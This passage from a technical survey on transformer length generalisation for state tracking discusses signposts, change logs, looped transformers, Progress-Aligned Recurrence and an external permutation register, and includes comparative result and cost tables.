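Huang and colleagues then extended the permutation model to longer chains by training it on its own answers. They first trained it on chains of five updates with correct states, then had it write out the states for chains of 10 and trained it on those. They repeated this with chains of 20 and 40. The final model was nearly perfect up to 160 updates, like the modulo-6 model.

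This needs no correct states for the longer chains. But the final model had trained on chains of up to 40 updates, so 160 is only four times that length. The proof shows that each round doubles the length the model can handle, until the task has no variable names left. The proof relies on the model already giving correct answers at the doubled length, since otherwise it would train on its own mistakes.

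The proof also restricts which parts of the attention matrix can change during training and requires a vocabulary that grows with chain length. An ordinary list of swaps has no unique names for attention to match.

### Which chains of thought have a length guarantee

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, extended the C-RASP theory to chains of thought. The theory's idealised learner generalises to unseen lengths if a C-RASP program can choose every token of the chain. But Kraus and colleagues prove that with a fixed vocabulary, such chains can solve only problems in TC⁰, no matter how long they are.

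The proof gives Alice the input and has Bob write the chain of thought. From the input, Bob needs only the program's counts at its last few positions. If there are c such counts and the input has n symbols, Alice's message to Bob has at most (n + 1)ᶜ possible values. A TC⁰ circuit can compute the counts and look up Bob's final answer in a table of that size. The table is large, with about a billion entries for three counts and 1,000 symbols, but its size is polynomial in n.

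If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, there is therefore no such chain of thought for composing permutations of five objects, even though a transformer can express a chain of thought that solves this problem. The idealised learner must then fail for some schedules of test lengths.

Kraus and colleagues identify two operations that block a general solution, and propose a remedy for each. The first operation is copying from an arbitrary place in the input or the chain. The second is finding the latest value written to a given place, which is the flip-flop problem.

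#### Signposts

The first remedy puts a unique token, or signpost, next to each item in the input and repeats it in the chain of thought. The model can then find the item by matching signposts. Longer inputs need more signposts, so the theory has to allow a growing vocabulary. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends C-RASP to C\*-RASP for this purpose. C\*-RASP programs can check whether two signposts match or have neighbouring numbers, but they can't have a special rule for a particular signpost, such as number 23. In training, the numbering starts at a random point, so the model also sees the signposts that longer tests use.

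#### Logging changes

The second remedy records both the old and the new value, but only when the value changes. In the example above, box A starts with the book, and the log then reads "book to apple" and "apple to cat". If the start counts as an arrival, the book and the apple each arrived once and left once. The cat arrived once and never left, so it is in the box. The model finds this by counting, without having to identify which entry came last.

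Counting fails if the log includes writes that change nothing. After "on, on, off", a light is off, but the log contains more "on" than "off" entries. Sarrof and colleagues found the same distinction in a task where transformers check whether a plan works. If every action changes everything listed in its effects, a C-RASP program can check the plan by counting. Otherwise, the task can contain the flip-flop problem.

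Kraus and colleagues prove that, with both remedies, a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, a standard model of general computation that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The chain uses four tokens per step of a one-tape machine. The idealised learner generalises to longer chains of this kind, provided the supply of signposts keeps growing.

#### Experiments

Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with 25 million parameters on inputs up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. For parity, the usual chain of thought, which writes a state for every bit, again failed on longer strings. Their version writes a new state only when the parity changes, so for 0010100 it writes "even, odd, even". The model keeps alternating until it has written one more state than there are ones in the input, without having to find any particular bit. C-RASP can compare those two counts.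 This version worked well up to twice the training length.

For five objects, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the change log improved accuracy further. Results were weaker when the models trained on up to 50 swaps, where only one run with both remedies generalised. The researchers suspect the other runs failed because they had too little training. As in the tests on 125 languages, they selected their best runs partly by accuracy on longer inputs.

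The errors fit the two obstacles. In a version with only two kinds of object, the model copied far fewer swaps incorrectly when it used signposts, but it often updated the state incorrectly at longer lengths. The change log kept both kinds of error low.

### Repeating the same layers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times, so it can do more steps on longer inputs without more weights. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* trained such models on 2 to 10 swaps of five objects, with one pass through the block per swap and only the final state as a label. With a single layer in the block, the model got 90.6% of sequences right at 11 to 19 swaps, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary transformer with similar computation.

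This advantage depended on the form of the input. Adding sine-wave position codes reduced the looped model's accuracy from 90.6% to 18.0%. Also writing each swap as several words instead of one symbol reduced it to 0.3%. Even the best looped models performed close to chance at 40 to 80 swaps.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked at how looped models find the next update. In their main task, the model follows links in a graph, and each symbol specifies the next link to take. The training inputs had at most 12 tokens. In one of the two designs they studied, the position that gives the answer stores the current place in the graph. On each pass, that position's attention moves one token further along the input, and it keeps moving past the 12th token.

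The vectors at the input positions also record which links the model has already used. At position 14, Liang and colleagues replaced the vector of a link that was about to be used ("ready") with its later "used" version, and the model then took the correct step in only 9.4% of cases. Adding the average difference between "ready" and "used" vectors, measured at positions 5 to 11, to the replacement raised accuracy back to 93.8%. A model that writes its chain of thought cannot mark its input in this way, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the vectors at earlier positions.

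At greater depths, the stored state and the marks became less reliable, and the model seldom corrected its errors. Looping therefore lets attention find the next update, but training does not make the repeated step exact.

### Progress-Aligned Recurrence

Wang and colleagues tried to make the repeated step more reliable with Progress-Aligned Recurrence (PAR), published in October 2026. They took a pretrained model with 24 layers and repeated the middle eight, using the first eight to read the input and the last eight to give an answer. They then made two changes:

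- After pass k, the model has to predict the state after the first k updates, rather than the final answer.
- After each pass, the model rescales every vector to the size it had after the first pass. This prevents the vectors from growing or shrinking over hundreds of passes.

They trained on up to 32 swaps of five objects and counted an answer as correct only if all five were in the right place. Averaged over six runs, PAR got 99.5% right at 256 swaps and 95.5% at 512, which is 16 times the longest training length. At 512 swaps, *Recurrent Looped Transformer* had reported 55.7% for its own model, and chain of thought on the same pretrained model as PAR scored 0.8%. The chain-of-thought model was also trained on the intermediate states, so that training alone can't explain PAR's advantage.

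Another experiment again used single swaps, but the model trained on sequences of at most 16 swaps and had to report the contents of only one box. Wang and colleagues measured an extrapolation factor, which is the length at which accuracy falls below halfway between chance and perfect, divided by the longest training length. Since the tests stopped at 256 swaps, the highest factor they could measure was 16.

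| Model | Extrapolation factor | Accuracy at 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, one pass | 1.6 | |
| 48 separate layers | 1.8 | |
| Looped, final answer as the target on every pass | 2.1 and 2.0 | 21% and 21% |
| Looped, PAR's targets without rescaling | 1.8 | 20% |
| Looped, rescaling with only the final answer as the target | 8 in the best of three runs | 26%, 19% and 36% |
| PAR | 16 in all three runs | 100%, 100% and 99% |

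Guessing gives 20%, so both changes were necessary. The starting weights also mattered. On even permutations of five objects, PAR reached a factor of 16 when it started from the ordinary pretrained model, but only about 1.4 when it started from a model that already solved the trained lengths in one pass, because that model kept its one-pass solution.

PAR can also work without intermediate labels. The first k updates are themselves a shorter problem, so the model's answer to that problem can serve as the target for pass k. The best version of this method reached 85% at 256 updates. The model also has to stop at the right time, because its answer gets worse within a few passes after it finishes. Wang and colleagues trained it to predict when it was done. At 512 swaps, it got 92.9% right this way, compared with 93.2% when given the correct number of passes.

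PAR was less reliable in larger models. For models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, average accuracy at 256 updates was 72%, 58% and 81%, although the best run at each size reached 100%. PAR also needs a task with a definite state after each step. It did not help models decide whether one point in a graph can be reached from another.

### An exact register outside the model

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) uses the language model only to read the updates. A small trained selector takes the model's internal vectors at the end of each event and picks the permutation that the event describes. A separate program then uses a 120-by-120 multiplication table to combine the permutations. The language model's weights stay unchanged.

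Without the layer or any written reasoning, a model with 0.8 billion parameters was right on 296 of 299 inputs with one event, but on only 2 of 299 with two. With the layer, it read every event correctly in all 299 inputs of 43,687 events each. On a new machine, it succeeded on 298 of 299 new inputs. In the one failure, it misread event 278. The register makes no errors of its own but can't correct a misread event, so the state was wrong at every later position. In a further test, the model succeeded 472 times out of 473.

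Lee also tested commercial models. These do not give access to their internal vectors, so the models listed the changes in a document as text, and the same kind of register combined them. Each document described people swapping rooms. With 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents by reasoning alone, while the other seven models did not solve all five. Lee tested seven models both with and without the register, and all seven solved all five documents with it. On StateBench problems with swaps and 32,000 tokens, GPT-6 Sol solved 0 of 30 alone and 30 of 30 with the register.

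However, the language model is unnecessary when events have a fixed format. A simple text-matching rule with the same register solved every room-swap document and took less than a millisecond for 1,000 swaps. The approach is more useful when events are harder to parse, but then reading them becomes the main difficulty. On free-form comments from software projects, a specially trained reader identified the recorded change 68.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for a baseline that used how common each value was. On questions about long conversations, the register reduced GPT-6.1 Terra's accuracy from 94.7% to 86.0%.

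### Costs and the work left for attention

| Approach | Extra tokens | Extra computation | Labels in training | What attention still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing each state | about 14 per swap in Kraus and colleagues' format | generating the tokens one at a time | every intermediate state | find the next update and copy the last state |
| Signposts and a change log | about 13 per swap, plus signposts in the input and a final count | generating the tokens one at a time | every step of the new format | match signposts and count changes |
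| Training on the model's own chains | the same as writing each state | extra rounds of generation and training | correct states for short chains only | find the next update, with sharper attention |
| PAR | none | eight more layers for each update | every intermediate state, or only final answers | find the next update on each pass |
| Exact-state layer | none with the selector, about 8 per event with a commercial model | one reading of the input and a table lookup per event | the change in each event for the selector, none for a commercial model | read each event |

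PAR avoids writing tokens but uses far more computation. For 512 updates, it applies 4,112 layers to the whole input, about 170 times as many as the original 24-layer model. The passes must run one after another, though each can process all positions in parallel. A model that writes its states sends each token through the 24 layers only once, if the software stores the earlier keys and values.

In Lee's tests, Sonnet 5.5 typically wrote about 27,700 tokens when it reasoned through 1,000 swaps, but only about 8,000 when it listed the changes for the exact-state layer. The median time fell from 136 seconds to 10, partly because the model could process several parts of the document at once, and the average cost fell by 55%.

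None of these approaches changes the attention formula. With written-out states or looping, the model has to apply only one update at each step. Signposts let attention search by content instead of position, and training on longer chains sharpens that search. A head that has to pick out one update is still subject to dilution. With the exact-state layer, the model doesn't have to combine updates at all.
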